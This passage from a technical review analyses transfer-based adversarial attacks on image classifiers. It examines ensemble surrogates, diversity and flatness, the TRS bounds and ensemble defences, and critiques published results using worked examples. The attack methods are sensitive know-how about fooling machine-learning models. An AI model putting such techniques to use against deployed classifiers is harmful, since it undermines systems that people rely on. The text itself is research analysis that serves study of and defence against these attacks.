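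The proof follows *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023), which derives such splits for a family of losses. It also notes that the normalised geometric mean of networks' probabilities is equivalent to averaging their logits. Under the formula, therefore, an attacker who averages the surrogates' losses maximises vulnerability plus diversity on those surrogates, while one who averages their logits maximises vulnerability alone. Yao and colleagues don't discuss this implication.

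In Dong and colleagues' comparison, averaging the surrogates' logits worked better than averaging their losses. The opposite might be expected if disagreement among the surrogates helped transfer. A likely reason for the result is that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a network's logits is close to zero when the network confidently gives the true label, and much larger when the network already errs. An attack on the average loss therefore puts the most weight on the surrogates it has already fooled, which can widen the disagreement without fooling the rest. Averaging logits gives every surrogate's logits the same weight. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the weighting also affects how easily the attack makes progress, but it offers no support for rewarding disagreement.

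Disagreement has the opposite effect when the target is itself an ensemble that averages its members' outputs. With squared loss, moving one term of the formula to the other side gives

$$\text{loss of the averaged output} = \text{average loss of the members} - \text{variance of the members' outputs}$$

Wood and colleagues trace this version to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). For a target that averages a very large number of models from the population, the loss equals the vulnerability, so an attacker gains nothing from variance. Yao and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders who combine several models should also seek diversity. This is compatible with the advice that attackers seek diversity, because that advice concerns the average loss of separate models rather than the loss of their combined output.

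### Why varied surrogates need not raise the variance

Both parts of the population loss are averages over all models at one fixed image, so replacing the surrogates can change them only by leading the attacker to a different image. Yao and colleagues nevertheless apply the diversity term directly to the attacker's choice of models. In a summary for non-specialists, they compare the surrogates to a team of cheating students and write that "they shouldn't be too similar".

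Varied surrogates can lower the variance, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the models in the population are of kind A and half are of kind B, the true label is +1, and the attack succeeds when a model's output is negative. The attacker can choose between two images.

| Image | Output of A | Output of B | Vulnerability | Variance | Population loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
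| First | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Second | −0.6 | −0.6 | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 | 100% |

If all the surrogates are of kind A, their average loss is 4 on the first image and 2.56 on the second, so the attacker chooses the first. With equal numbers of A and B, the average losses are 2 and 2.56, and the attacker chooses the second. The varied set of surrogates produces the better attack, but the whole benefit comes from higher vulnerability, since the population variance falls from 1 to 0.

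Varying the surrogates may therefore be good advice, even though the diversity term doesn't justify it. In this example, the varied set works better because it represents the population better, which is the sampling argument again.

Yao and colleagues also prove a version of the formula for the surrogates themselves:

$$L_E(x) = (\hat m - y)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - \hat m)^2$$

where m̂ is the surrogates' average output. This is equally exact, but it describes the empirical loss and gives no information about how far that lies from the population loss. When all the surrogates in the example are of kind A, their variance at the first image is 0, although the population variance is 1. Yao and colleagues define diversity over the population but then measure it with the surrogate formula, so this difference affects how one should read their experiments.

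Wood and colleagues warn against maximising diversity even in ensembles built for accuracy. Greater diversity lowers such an ensemble's expected loss only if its members' average bias and variance stay the same, and these often change when diversity does. In one of their MNIST experiments, an ensemble of networks with 20 hidden units was much more diverse than one of networks with 100. The larger networks still made the better ensemble because their individual bias and variance were lower. An attacker faces a similar problem, since a change that raises the variance may lower the vulnerability by more.

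### When disagreement reduces success

Even when the population variance rises, the attack may fool fewer models, since loss and success rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose again that the true label is +1 and a negative output counts as success. If every model in the population starts with the same output, raising half the outputs by 1 and lowering the other half by 1 leaves the mean unchanged and increases the variance from 0 to 1.

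| Mean output | Outputs | Vulnerability | Variance | Population loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | all 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 and −0.8 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.64 | 50% |
| −0.2 | all −0.2 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 | 100% |
| −0.2 | 0.8 and −1.2 | 1.44 | 1 | 2.44 | 50% |

The added spread raises the loss by exactly 1 in both cases. When the average model classifies the adversarial example correctly, the spread pushes half the models over the decision boundary, and the attack's success rate rises from 0% to 50%. When the average model already misclassifies the example, the same spread moves half of them back to the correct side, and the success rate falls from 100% to 50%.

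Success corresponds to zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*, extended the definitions of bias and variance to this case. He replaced the average prediction with the most common one and defined the variance v as the share of models that disagree with it. A longer version of the paper, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proves that with two classes and no noise in the labels,

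$$\text{error rate} = \begin{cases} v & \text{if the most common answer is right} \\ 1 - v & \text{if the most common answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Domingos studied models trained on different data, but the algebra holds for any population of models. For an attacker, the error rate is the success rate of an untargeted attack. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* lists the fact that variance can be negative among the "major shortcomings" of earlier decompositions. In Domingos's version, variance is never negative, and only its effect on the error changes sign.

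Over a whole set of images, disagreement among models raises the success rate of a weak attack and lowers that of a strong one. Suppose an attack fools most models on 30% of images and fails against most models on the other 70%, and on every image a tenth of the models disagree with the majority. The success rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%. If three tenths disagree instead, it rises to 42%. For a stronger attack that fools most models on 70% of images, the same increase in disagreement lowers the success rate from 66% to 58%.

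Disagreement between models hurts an untargeted attack less when there are more than two classes, because a model's answer can differ from the majority's wrong answer and still be wrong. Suppose 60% of models classify a picture of a dog as a wolf, 30% give other wrong answers, and 10% correctly classify it as a dog. An untargeted attack succeeds on 90% of the models, even though 40% disagree with the most common answer. A targeted attack aiming for "wolf" succeeds on only 60%. The spread of predictions may therefore matter much more for targeted attacks, which also gained the most from ensembles in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

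A better measure of disagreement wouldn't remove the sign change. Wood and colleagues prove that, under zero-one loss, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error must depend on the true label, whatever rule combines the members' answers. If three models vote "cat", "cat" and "dog" on a picture of a cat, their average error is 1/3 and the majority's is 0, so the disagreement adds 1/3 to the error rate. If the picture shows a dog, their average error is 2/3 and the majority's is 1, so the disagreement removes 1/3. The votes are the same in both cases, so any measure computed from them alone would have the same value. The variance in squared loss is such a measure, so it isn't enough by itself to determine whether the disagreement helps an attacker.

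### The experiments with 54 networks

Yao and colleagues also measured loss and variance when they used small networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to attack a ResNet-18. They used six architectures, three fully connected and three convolutional, with one to three hidden or convolutional layers. They trained each with three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which gives 54 networks. They ran the momentum attack for 20 steps, twice the usual number, to maximise cross-entropy. Their plots instead use squared error, which matches the main formula.

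As the number of steps grew, the success rate and the loss rose steadily on all three datasets. The variance was about a tenth of the loss, and its trend varied. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, it kept rising for the fully connected networks, while for the convolutional networks it fell with weak weight decay and rose with strong weight decay.

Yao and colleagues conclude that vulnerability accounts for most of the change in transferability error. They describe an early phase in which loss and variance rise together, possibly followed by an overfitting phase with a trade-off between diversity and model complexity. They compare the rise and fall to findings that a network's variance can grow and then shrink as the network gets wider, but leave a full explanation to later work.

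The rise and fall may have a simpler explanation. Suppose every model outputs exactly +1 or −1, the true label is +1, and the attack fools a share p of the models. The mean output is then 1 − 2p, so the vulnerability is 4p² and the variance is 4p(1 − p).

| Share of models fooled | Vulnerability | Variance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 0.36 | 3.60 |
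| 99% | 3.92 | 0.04 | 3.96 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The variance rises until the attack fools half the models, then falls as it fools the rest. This fall can happen without overfitting, because the total loss and the success rate rise throughout. The total loss is ten times the variance when the attack fools 90% of the models and about a hundred times when it fools 99%. We should therefore expect a small variance when the attack fools nearly all the surrogates. These numbers may not hold exactly for real networks, which give graded outputs for ten classes.

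This example also helps explain the trade-off between vulnerability and diversity, which appears here because the outputs have limits. The highest possible loss requires every model to output −1, which leaves no variance. Yao and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the mathematical form of their equation, but the equation alone doesn't create one, since two terms in a sum can both grow.

In the runs with up to 18 surrogates, loss and variance rose with success on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the variance sometimes fell while success rose. But it was about 100 times smaller than the loss, so Yao and colleagues infer that it had little effect on success.

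The formula itself may cause part of the increase in variance on the two simpler datasets. For N surrogates drawn independently from a population with variance σ², the surrogate formula gives an average of σ²(1 − 1/N) at any fixed image. That is 0 for one surrogate, half of σ² for two and 94% of σ² for 18, even if the population's predictions never change. Wood and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added regression trees to an ensemble: the measured diversity grew with the number of trees, although the trees' average bias and variance stayed constant. Yao and colleagues' surrogates were not identically distributed, and each new set produced new adversarial examples, so this effect probably explains only part of the increase they saw.

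Even a variance that is small compared with the loss can affect how many models an attack fools. Suppose the true label is +1, half the models output 0.15, and the other half output −0.05. The attack fools half the models, with a vulnerability of 0.9025 and a variance of 0.01. Without that variance, every model would output 0.05 and the attack would fool none of them. Comparing the sizes is even less certain if the measurements used logits, as Yao and colleagues propose for tasks with more than two classes, because adding 5 to every logit of one network changes its squared error and the variance across networks but not its predictions.

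Yao and colleagues also repeated the step experiment on CIFAR-100. Surrogates with weaker weight decay produced higher success, loss and variance, which they take as further support for the decomposition. But the decomposition is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever the attacks do. The experiments could test only whether greater diversity improves transfer, and in this one diversity rose together with vulnerability. The result also fits poorly with their advice to use simpler surrogates, although they limit that advice to cases of overfitting.

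None of these experiments varied diversity while holding vulnerability and the number of surrogates fixed. They also couldn't measure how much unseen models disagree, because each dataset had only one target. Yao and colleagues could have run a more direct test by attacking different sets of 18 of the 54 networks, chosen to be equally strong but more or less varied, and then measuring the mean, the variance and the success rate on the other 36. This would have shown whether varied surrogates raise the variance among unseen models, and whether a higher variance makes the attack fool more of them.

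## Does flatness cause transfer?

Chen and colleagues listed flatness as one cause of transfer, but their experiments couldn't separate it from the other changes their attack makes. Other attacks that search for flat regions often transfer well too, but many of them also use more computation or average gradients from many nearby images, and either could explain the improvement. A fair test would change only the flatness, keeping the surrogate loss, computation and averaging the same.

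### Flat in the image or flat in the weights

Researchers use "flat" for two properties. An adversarial example is flat in input space if the surrogate's loss changes little when the pixels change slightly. A surrogate is flat in weight space if its training loss changes little when its weights change slightly.

*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) studies flatness in weight space. Earlier work had found that adversarial examples transfer better from a surrogate whose training stops early. *Going Further* links this to the sharpness of the training loss, and reports that adversarial examples transfer better still from surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. The attack can stay the same in such a comparison, so gradient averaging is not a confounder. But a different training method changes the whole network, including its accuracy and input gradients. The comparison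 therefore tests whether flat training produces better surrogates, not whether flat adversarial examples on a given surrogate transfer better than sharp ones.

Weight-space flatness can't cause transfer by itself. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by b and then by a. With a = b = 1, or with a = 10 and b = 0.1, the output equals the input, so both versions have the same adversarial examples. But at an input of 1, raising b by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 in the first version and by 1 in the second, so the second is less flat. Any benefit from training for flatness must come from the different function it tends to produce.

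Flatness in the weights and flatness in the image are related, though. If a network's first layer multiplies the image x by a matrix W, shifting the image by δ has the same effect as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W. So if the loss at x barely changes under such weight changes, it also barely changes under the matching pixel changes. However, training encourages this flatness at the training images, and an attack ends at a different image.

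### Penalising steep gradients

The input-space claim has its clearest statement in the work of Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*. They assume that, of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one with the smaller maximum gradient length nearby tends to transfer better. Their attack therefore looks for

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\Big[\ell(x') - \lambda \max_{\|z-x'\|\le\zeta}\|\nabla \ell(z)\|_2\Big]$$

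where ζ is the radius of the neighbourhood and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The assumption doesn't require the two examples to have equal loss, but cross-entropy is nearly flat where the network is still confidently right. With two classes, its slope with respect to the gap between their scores is about 0.007 when the right class leads by 5 and 0.993 when the wrong class leads by 5. A penalty on steep gradients can therefore hinder the attack, and comparing two examples' flatness is informative only when their losses are similar.

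Ge and colleagues added the penalty to two standard attacks, using Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, and measured success on seven unseen models. Average success rose by 5.3 percentage points for the plain iterative attack and by 7.2 for the momentum attack. In a separate comparison on four unseen networks, the penalty raised the plain attack's average success from about 30% to 40%, but made it take nine times as long. A faster approximation reached 39% in 1.8 times the original run time. All three versions fooled the surrogate every time, but they may have reached different losses.

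Extra computation alone is an unlikely explanation, since Dong and colleagues found that running the plain attack for more steps made it transfer worse. What the attack does with the extra gradients may matter more. The cheaper approximation replaces second derivatives with a weighted average of two gradients:

$$(1-\delta)\,\nabla\ell(z) + \delta\,\nabla\ell(z^{*})$$

Here z is a random neighbour of the current image, and z* lies one small step downhill from z. With the recommended δ = 0.5, this is a plain average of the gradients at z and z*. The full attack, PGN, repeats the calculation at 20 random neighbours, so each step averages 40 gradients.

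### Flatness or averaging

Averaging gradients over neighbouring images smooths out fine detail in the surrogate's loss, which can help transfer even if the attack never reaches a flat point. One example is the classifier with the score x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), from the discussion of shared directions. Its gradient at a single point comes mostly from the ripple in x₂, which the other classifier doesn't share. The average gradient over a neighbourhood many ripples wide is close to (1, 0, 0), the direction that fools both.

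*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* includes the necessary control, a momentum attack that averages gradients over random neighbours but has no flatness penalty. The table compares success rates (%) from a single Inception-v3 surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. The plain momentum results come from Ge and colleagues, and the others come from *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*. The two papers' PGN results agree to within a percentage point. The two hardened targets were adversarially trained.

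| Attack | Gradients per step | ResNet-101 | Hardened Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | 49.0 | 22.6 | 10.9 |
| Momentum with neighbour averaging | 20 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 43.2 |
| PGN | 40 | 81.6 | 64.4 | 46.2 |

Averaging accounts for about nine-tenths of PGN's advantage over plain momentum on these targets. The remaining gain of two to six points could come from the penalty or from averaging twice as many gradients.

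Ge and colleagues also varied δ with the neighbourhood fixed. At δ = 0 the penalty disappears and only the neighbour averaging remains. Success rose with δ and peaked at 0.5, which suggests that the penalty helps. But raising δ from 0 to 0.5 also increases the number of gradients averaged from 20 to 40. Ge and colleagues acknowledged "a lack of theoretical analysis regarding the relationship between flatness and transferability".

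### What the 2025 bound guarantees

A theorem that includes flatness followed in the work of Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they let the surrogates and targets come from different populations. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with the signs reversed so that a higher loss means a stronger attack, their bound is

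$$L_T(x) \;\ge\; L_E(x) - \underbrace{\Big[L_E(x) - \min_{\|e\|_2\le\rho} L_E(x+e)\Big]}_{\text{sharpness}} - \frac{D}{c_1} - c_2 r - C_N$$

L_T is the expected loss over the target population, and L_E is again the empirical loss. Sharpness is the largest fall in L_E within a distance ρ of the adversarial example. D measures the discrepancy between the two populations, counting only images whose expected loss on the surrogate population is at least 1 − r. c₁ and c₂ balance the discrepancy penalty against the penalty for r. The last term, C_N, allows for an unrepresentative sample of surrogates.

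The first two terms combine into the lowest average loss near the example, so flatness alone doesn't improve the bound. An example with a loss of 0.9 that falls to 0.6 nearby has the same guarantee as a flat example with a loss of 0.6. Flattening helps only if it lowers the loss at the example by less than it reduces the nearby drop.

In the simplest version of the bound, c₁ is 1, the penalty for r disappears, and D is the largest difference between L_T and the expected loss on the surrogate population over the images considered. This part of the guarantee is true almost by definition, because the adversarial example is one of those images. It shows what could go wrong, but an attacker can't calculate D without knowing the targets.

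The confidence term shrinks as N grows. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$C_N \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{d}{2}\ln\!\big(1+\gamma^2/\rho^2\big)}{2(N-1)}}$$

where d is the number of pixel values and γ is the size of the perturbation. Zheng and colleagues define γ as a cap per pixel value, but the standard derivation needs the perturbation's Euclidean length. Their untargeted attack changes each pixel value by up to 4 and searches for nearby losses within 0.5, so γ/ρ can be as large as 8. With 268,203 pixel values and their 200 surrogates, C_N is then about 37.5, although the loss can't exceed 1. Bringing C_N below 1 would take about 280,000 independent surrogates. With one surrogate the term is infinite, so the theorem can't explain the single-surrogate results of Ge and colleagues.

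### Flat examples that don't transfer

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) question whether flatness is enough in *Transferability Bound Theory*. They separate local effectiveness, which is how well an example fools the surrogate, from a transfer-related loss, which depends on how the surrogate and target differ. In its simplest form, the split is an identity:

$$\ell_{\text{target}}(x) = \ell_{\text{surrogate}}(x) - \big[\ell_{\text{surrogate}}(x) - \ell_{\text{target}}(x)\big]$$

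Flatness on the surrogate helps an adversarial example keep a high loss on the target only if the two models differ in certain ways, such as by a small shift in the loss landscape. Suppose example A has a surrogate loss of 5 that falls to 1 at a distance of 0.1, while example B has a loss of 4 that stays above 3.8 within that distance. If the target's loss landscape is the surrogate's shifted by 0.1, B's loss on the target stays above 3.8, but A's may fall to 1. If the target's output instead doesn't depend on the pattern that B exploits, B's loss on the target could be close to zero, however flat the surrogate's loss is around B.

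Fan and colleagues based an attack called TPA on their analysis. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, TPA penalises the average length of gradients near the adversarial example, so it also optimises for a kind of flatness. Good results for TPA would therefore not show that flatness is unimportant.

Zheng and colleagues tested TPA and five other flatness-seeking attacks on 31 unseen models, using the same five surrogates for each attack. In the untargeted tests, with a budget of 4, the momentum attack had an average success rate of 30.1%. Two of the six flatness-seeking attacks did better, at 34.5%, two did about as well, and two did worse, including TPA at 28.2%. In the targeted tests, with a budget of 16, the momentum attack averaged 1.9%. Three flatness-seeking attacks reached between 15% and 20%, two reached 2.4% and 5.4%, and TPA reached 0.5%. Flatness may matter more for targeted attacks,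 but the methods also differ in how they average gradients. These rankings may not hold elsewhere, because Zheng and colleagues were testing competitors to their own attack and the untargeted budget was a quarter of the usual one.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* also objects that an area can look flat by a measure of flatness even though the loss changes sharply close by. An attack that settles in an area with this deceptive flatness may overfit its surrogate. The paper defines two such measures within a radius ξ of the example. The zeroth-order measure is the largest fall in loss, and the first-order measure is ξ times the largest gradient length.

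The exact first-order measure always reflects a sharp fall inside its radius. For the loss to fall by 2 units over a distance of 0.5, its slope must be at least 4 somewhere along the way, so the first-order measure is never smaller than the zeroth-order one. A sharp fall can go undetected only if it lies outside the radius, or if the attack misses it by checking only a few random points. Both can easily happen in 268,203 dimensions, and combining the two measures over the same radius solves neither problem.

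The proposed attack, AFA, combines them anyway, and its ablation appears to support the idea. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding the combined measure to neighbour averaging raised average success on six targets from 58.5% to 67.5%. But this change also added three gradients per neighbour, to stop the combined objective from pointing the wrong way in later steps. With the default settings, the four gradients have weights of 0.9984, 1.0016, 0.9984 and 1.0016, so the update is almost a plain sum, nearly the same as PGN's calculation at twice as many points. The update still includes PGN's penalty, because averaging the gradients at an uphill point and a downhill one produces it, but explicitly combining the two measures contributes almost nothing.

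The ablation compares an average of 20 gradients with an average of 80, and run time rose from 0.62 to 2.34 seconds. The extra gradients may not explain the whole gain, since AFA improved only slightly with more than 13 neighbours. Averaging gradients over 80 random neighbours would show how much the choice of points matters.

### Flatness across several surrogates

A search that uses the surrogates' average loss can settle where the average is flat but the individual losses are not, as can happen with Chen and colleagues' flatness component. An unseen model may behave more like one of the surrogates than like their average, so an attacker may need an example around which each surrogate's loss is flat.

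Zheng and colleagues tested this with their attack, DRAP. They fine-tuned five networks with large constant learning rates and saved each network's weights after each of 40 epochs, which gave 200 surrogates. The high learning rates keep each network moving around a broad region of low training loss, so the extra surrogates come from flatness in weight space. DRAP then uses the surrogates one at a time. For each one, it searches for the nearby image on which that surrogate's loss is lowest and computes the next update from that image.

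The table shows untargeted success rates (%) for different versions of the flatness search, averaged over each group of targets. "Transformer-like" covers transformers and related architectures.

| Flatness search | Convolutional | Transformer-like | Hardened convolutional | Hardened transformer-like | All 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 36.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 43.6 |
| Shared nearby image, joint updates | 77.4 | 47.0 | 19.9 | 14.3 | 43.9 |
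| Shared nearby image, separate updates | 80.2 | 39.0 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 44.9 |
| Separate nearby images and updates (DRAP) | 80.3 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 20.2 | 46.2 |

Comparing DRAP with and without its flatness search is the best available test of input-space flatness. Both versions use the same surrogates and follow one surrogate's gradient in each update, so DRAP doesn't gain from averaging over neighbours. The flatness search added about 2.5 points overall, and between 1.1 and 2.2 points when Zheng and colleagues combined DRAP with three methods that transform the input image. But it also raised the number of gradient evaluations per image from 200 to about 1,075, and they don't report whether the two versions reach the same surrogate loss.

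Other parts of the method matter more than the flatness search. Without that search, the method still beat the momentum attack on the five original networks by 13.5 points, though it also took more steps and updated on one surrogate at a time. Removing all surrogates of one kind lowered success on targets of that kind by up to 32.5 points.

Searching separately for each surrogate gained 1.3 points over a shared search with separate updates. This is consistent with the idea that each surrogate's flatness matters, although the theorem includes only the flatness of the average. The version with joint updates did best on ordinary transformer-like targets and worst on hardened ones, so how an attack combines the surrogates can matter more than how it searches for flatness.

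If flatness-seeking attacks and ensembles helped only by removing the same quirks of individual surrogates, each should help less when the other is also used. Results from Ge and colleagues allow a rough check. The table shows average attack success (%) on four unseen networks, three of them adversarially trained, for three Inception-type surrogates used singly and together.

| Surrogates | Momentum | PGN |
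|---|---|---|
| One (average over the three) | 26.0 | 68.1 |
| All three | 40.8 | 87.1 |

The ensemble added 14.7 points to the momentum attack and 19.0 to PGN, so the benefits of the ensemble and PGN show no sign of overlapping. But PGN's advantage comes largely from averaging over neighbouring images, so this result mainly shows that averaging over images and averaging over models work well together. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that AFA beat six other attacks on all six pairs of surrogates drawn from four networks, but it doesn't test those pairs with the same amount of averaging and no flatness penalty.

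With several surrogates, unlike with one, the average loss can be flat around an example without each surrogate's loss being flat. If flatness causes transfer, then among examples with equal average loss, those that are flat for every surrogate should transfer better than those that are flat only on average. The gain of 1.3 points modestly supports this. Flatness doesn't predict that adding surrogates will improve transfer, because in the bound of Zheng and colleagues that benefit comes from the confidence term, and from a smaller discrepancy if the new surrogates make the surrogate population more like the targets.

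## Should the surrogates agree or differ?

Published attacks follow opposite principles about how different the surrogates should be from one another, a conflict Yao and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Ghost Networks, SMER, and attacks on Bayesian surrogates add variety. Others, such as SVRE, AdaEA, and Chen and colleagues' gradient-agreement component, try to reduce the differences between the surrogates' gradients. Papers on both sides report better transfer than a plain ensemble. Part of the conflict arises because researchers use "diversity" for three different quantities.

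### Three quantities called diversity

Yao and colleagues' upper bound includes the dependence between the surrogates' trained parameters. This dependence reflects how the attacker obtained the models and doesn't measure how differently the models behave.

Prediction variance, the diversity term in the formula for population loss, is the spread of the models' outputs at the finished adversarial example. Gradient disagreement is how much the surrogates' gradients differ in direction while the attack is running. Researchers usually measure it with the cosine of the angle between gradients.

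Models with very different outputs don't necessarily have very different gradients, though Yao and colleagues suggest that they probably do. For example, the scores x₁ and x₁ + 2 always differ by 2, but their gradients are identical. Models can also have very different gradients and still give the same output at some inputs. The scores x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ + 3x₃ are equal wherever x₂ = x₃, but the cosine between their gradients is only 0.1.

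### Different models, one perturbation

The second pair of models extends to any number of models. Model i has the score s + 3pᵢ, where every model uses the coordinate s and only model i uses pᵢ. A model classifies the image correctly when its score is positive. The clean image has s = 1 and every pᵢ = 0, and the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.5. Lowering s by 1.5 gives every model a score of −0.5, so one perturbation fools all of them even though their gradients are barely aligned.

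An attack on a single surrogate doesn't find that perturbation. It spends most of its budget on the private coordinate and leaves an unseen model with a score of 0.53, which is still correct. If the attacker instead lowers the average score of N surrogates, the unseen model's score becomes

$$1 - \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1 + 9/N}}$$

This first drops below zero with eight surrogates. All eight then have the same score, about −1.19, so their prediction variance is zero. The differences between the models helped the attacker find a perturbation on which they all agree.

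Differences help only if the surrogates still resemble the target. Suppose two surrogate gradients of equal length each have a cosine of 0.2 with the target's gradient. Their average also has a cosine of 0.2 if they are identical, but 0.28 if they are orthogonal. However, a second surrogate that differs more from the first may also be less like the target. If the gradients are orthogonal but the second has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's, the average has a cosine of 0.21. If the second has a cosine of zero, the average falls to 0.14, worse than the first surrogate alone.

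### Bounds for a pair of models

*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves lower and upper bounds on transfer from model F to model G. The bounds depend on gradient alignment and smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in the input.

The lower bound for targeted attacks rests on a simple geometric fact. Let the perturbation have length ε, and let S be the cosine between the two models' gradients. Call the distance that the perturbation moves down a model's loss gradient its progress on that model. (A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen label.) Then

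$$\text{progress on } G \;\ge\; \text{progress on } F - \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

Progress can't exceed ε, and the deduction is already ε when S is 0.5, so the inequality no longer guarantees any progress on G. At 0.04, the highest average cosine that Liu and colleagues measured, the deduction is 1.39ε.

The theorem turns this into a probability. If the attack always succeeds on F and both models classify every clean image correctly, it becomes

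$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; \frac{q_F - q_G - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}}{\varepsilon - q_G}$$

Here q_F is the progress needed on the image where F is easiest to fool, and q_G is the progress needed on the image where G is hardest to fool. An allowance for curvature, βε²/2 divided by the gradient's length, lowers q_F and raises q_G. S is now the smallest cosine over all images and labels.

The guarantee is above zero only if G's hardest image needs less progress than F's easiest one, by some margin. Even identical models don't meet this condition, although every successful example transfers between them. Yang and colleagues describe the bound as C − k√(1 − S) with C and k both positive, but C can be positive only when q_F exceeds q_G. The bound shows how alignment could help transfer, but it doesn't guarantee any transfer in ordinary cases.

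For the upper bound, Yang and colleagues use the fact that one perturbation can't follow two dissimilar gradients at once. On at least one of the models, its progress is at most ε√((1 + S)/2). This leads to

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

where ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean images, ℓ_min is the smallest loss for the chosen wrong label on any clean image, and B is the greatest gradient length. S is now the largest cosine, and the bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

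The table uses invented values: average clean losses of 0.1, ℓ_min = 5 and εB = 1.

| Curvature term βε² | Bound for parallel gradients (S = 1) | Bound for orthogonal gradients (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 25% |
| 3.5 | none | none |

For smooth models, making the gradients orthogonal barely changes the bound. For models with high curvature, the theorem gives no bound, because their gradients can become more aligned within the range of perturbations the attack allows. The case S = 1 includes two copies of the same model, so an 8% limit on transfer in that case also applies to direct attacks. The theorem is therefore most informative when even direct attacks rarely succeed.

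Both bounds rise with gradient similarity. Yao and colleagues summarise this work the other way round, as suggesting that *less* similarity improves transfer.

Neither bound explains why ensembles help. Both hold however the attacker computes the perturbation, so F can be any member of an ensemble, but the formulas include neither the number of surrogates nor their similarity. Treating the averaged ensemble as a single model F doesn't resolve this, although its gradient may be better aligned with the target's. With the cosine of 0.02 used earlier for Liu and colleagues' networks, averaging four surrogates raises the cosine with the target to only 0.039, far below the 0.5 that the lower bound would need.

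Another result by Yang and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues discuss at length, does not use gradients. If two models, F and G, each err on at most a share η of clean images, and the attack shifts the distribution of images by at most ρ in total variation, the models give different answers on at most 2η + ρ of the adversarial examples. This bound does not guarantee transfer, because an effective attack makes ρ large. If the attack fools F on a share s of images without changing their true labels, ρ must be at least s − η. The bound implies that G errs on at least s − 2η − ρ of the images, but this value is at most s − 2η − (s − η) = −η, which is never positive.

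### Defences that make models differ

Yang and colleagues used their analysis to build a defence. They trained three networks together and penalised both the alignment of their gradients and the length of the steepest gradient near each training image. The second penalty acts directly on B, and they expect it to lower β too.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Budgets are in the maximum norm, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Transfer rates are averaged over the six ordered pairs of networks. The last two columns show how often the three networks together still answered correctly under a 50-step attack on all of them.

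| Training method | Transfer between members, budget 0.04 | Correct under joint attack, budget 0.01 | Correct under joint attack, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1 | not reported | not reported |
| GAL (penalises alignment) | 78.2 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Alignment penalty from TRS alone | not reported | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE (separates fragile features) | 14.2 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| TRS (penalises alignment and steepness) | 23.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

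Penalising alignment alone left most transfer intact, as the theory predicts for models that aren't smooth. Adding the steepness penalty reduced transfer much further. Yang and colleagues report that this penalty contributed slightly more than the alignment penalty.

DVERGE had less transfer between its members than TRS but was easier to fool as a group. The joint attack is an ensemble attack with the three members as surrogates. At half the budget of the transfer test, it left DVERGE correct on only 10.5% of images, although an example built on one member fooled another only 14% of the time. Low transfer between models is therefore no proof that a perturbation against all of them is hard to find. (The joint attack has to change the group's combined answer, which may not require fooling every member.)

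Yang and colleagues also attacked the defended groups using ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight networks as surrogates, with 18 attempts per image. At a perturbation budget of 0.06, accuracy was above 25% for TRS and below 6% for the other methods.

### What SVRE reduces

SVRE, an attack by Xiong and colleagues, borrows a technique for training networks on random samples of data. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe its central step in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*. Starting from the current image xₜ, SVRE takes a series of trial steps, each with one randomly chosen surrogate k. At the trial image x̃, it uses the direction

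$$g = \nabla \ell_k(\tilde x) - \nabla \ell_k(x_t) + \bar g(x_t)$$

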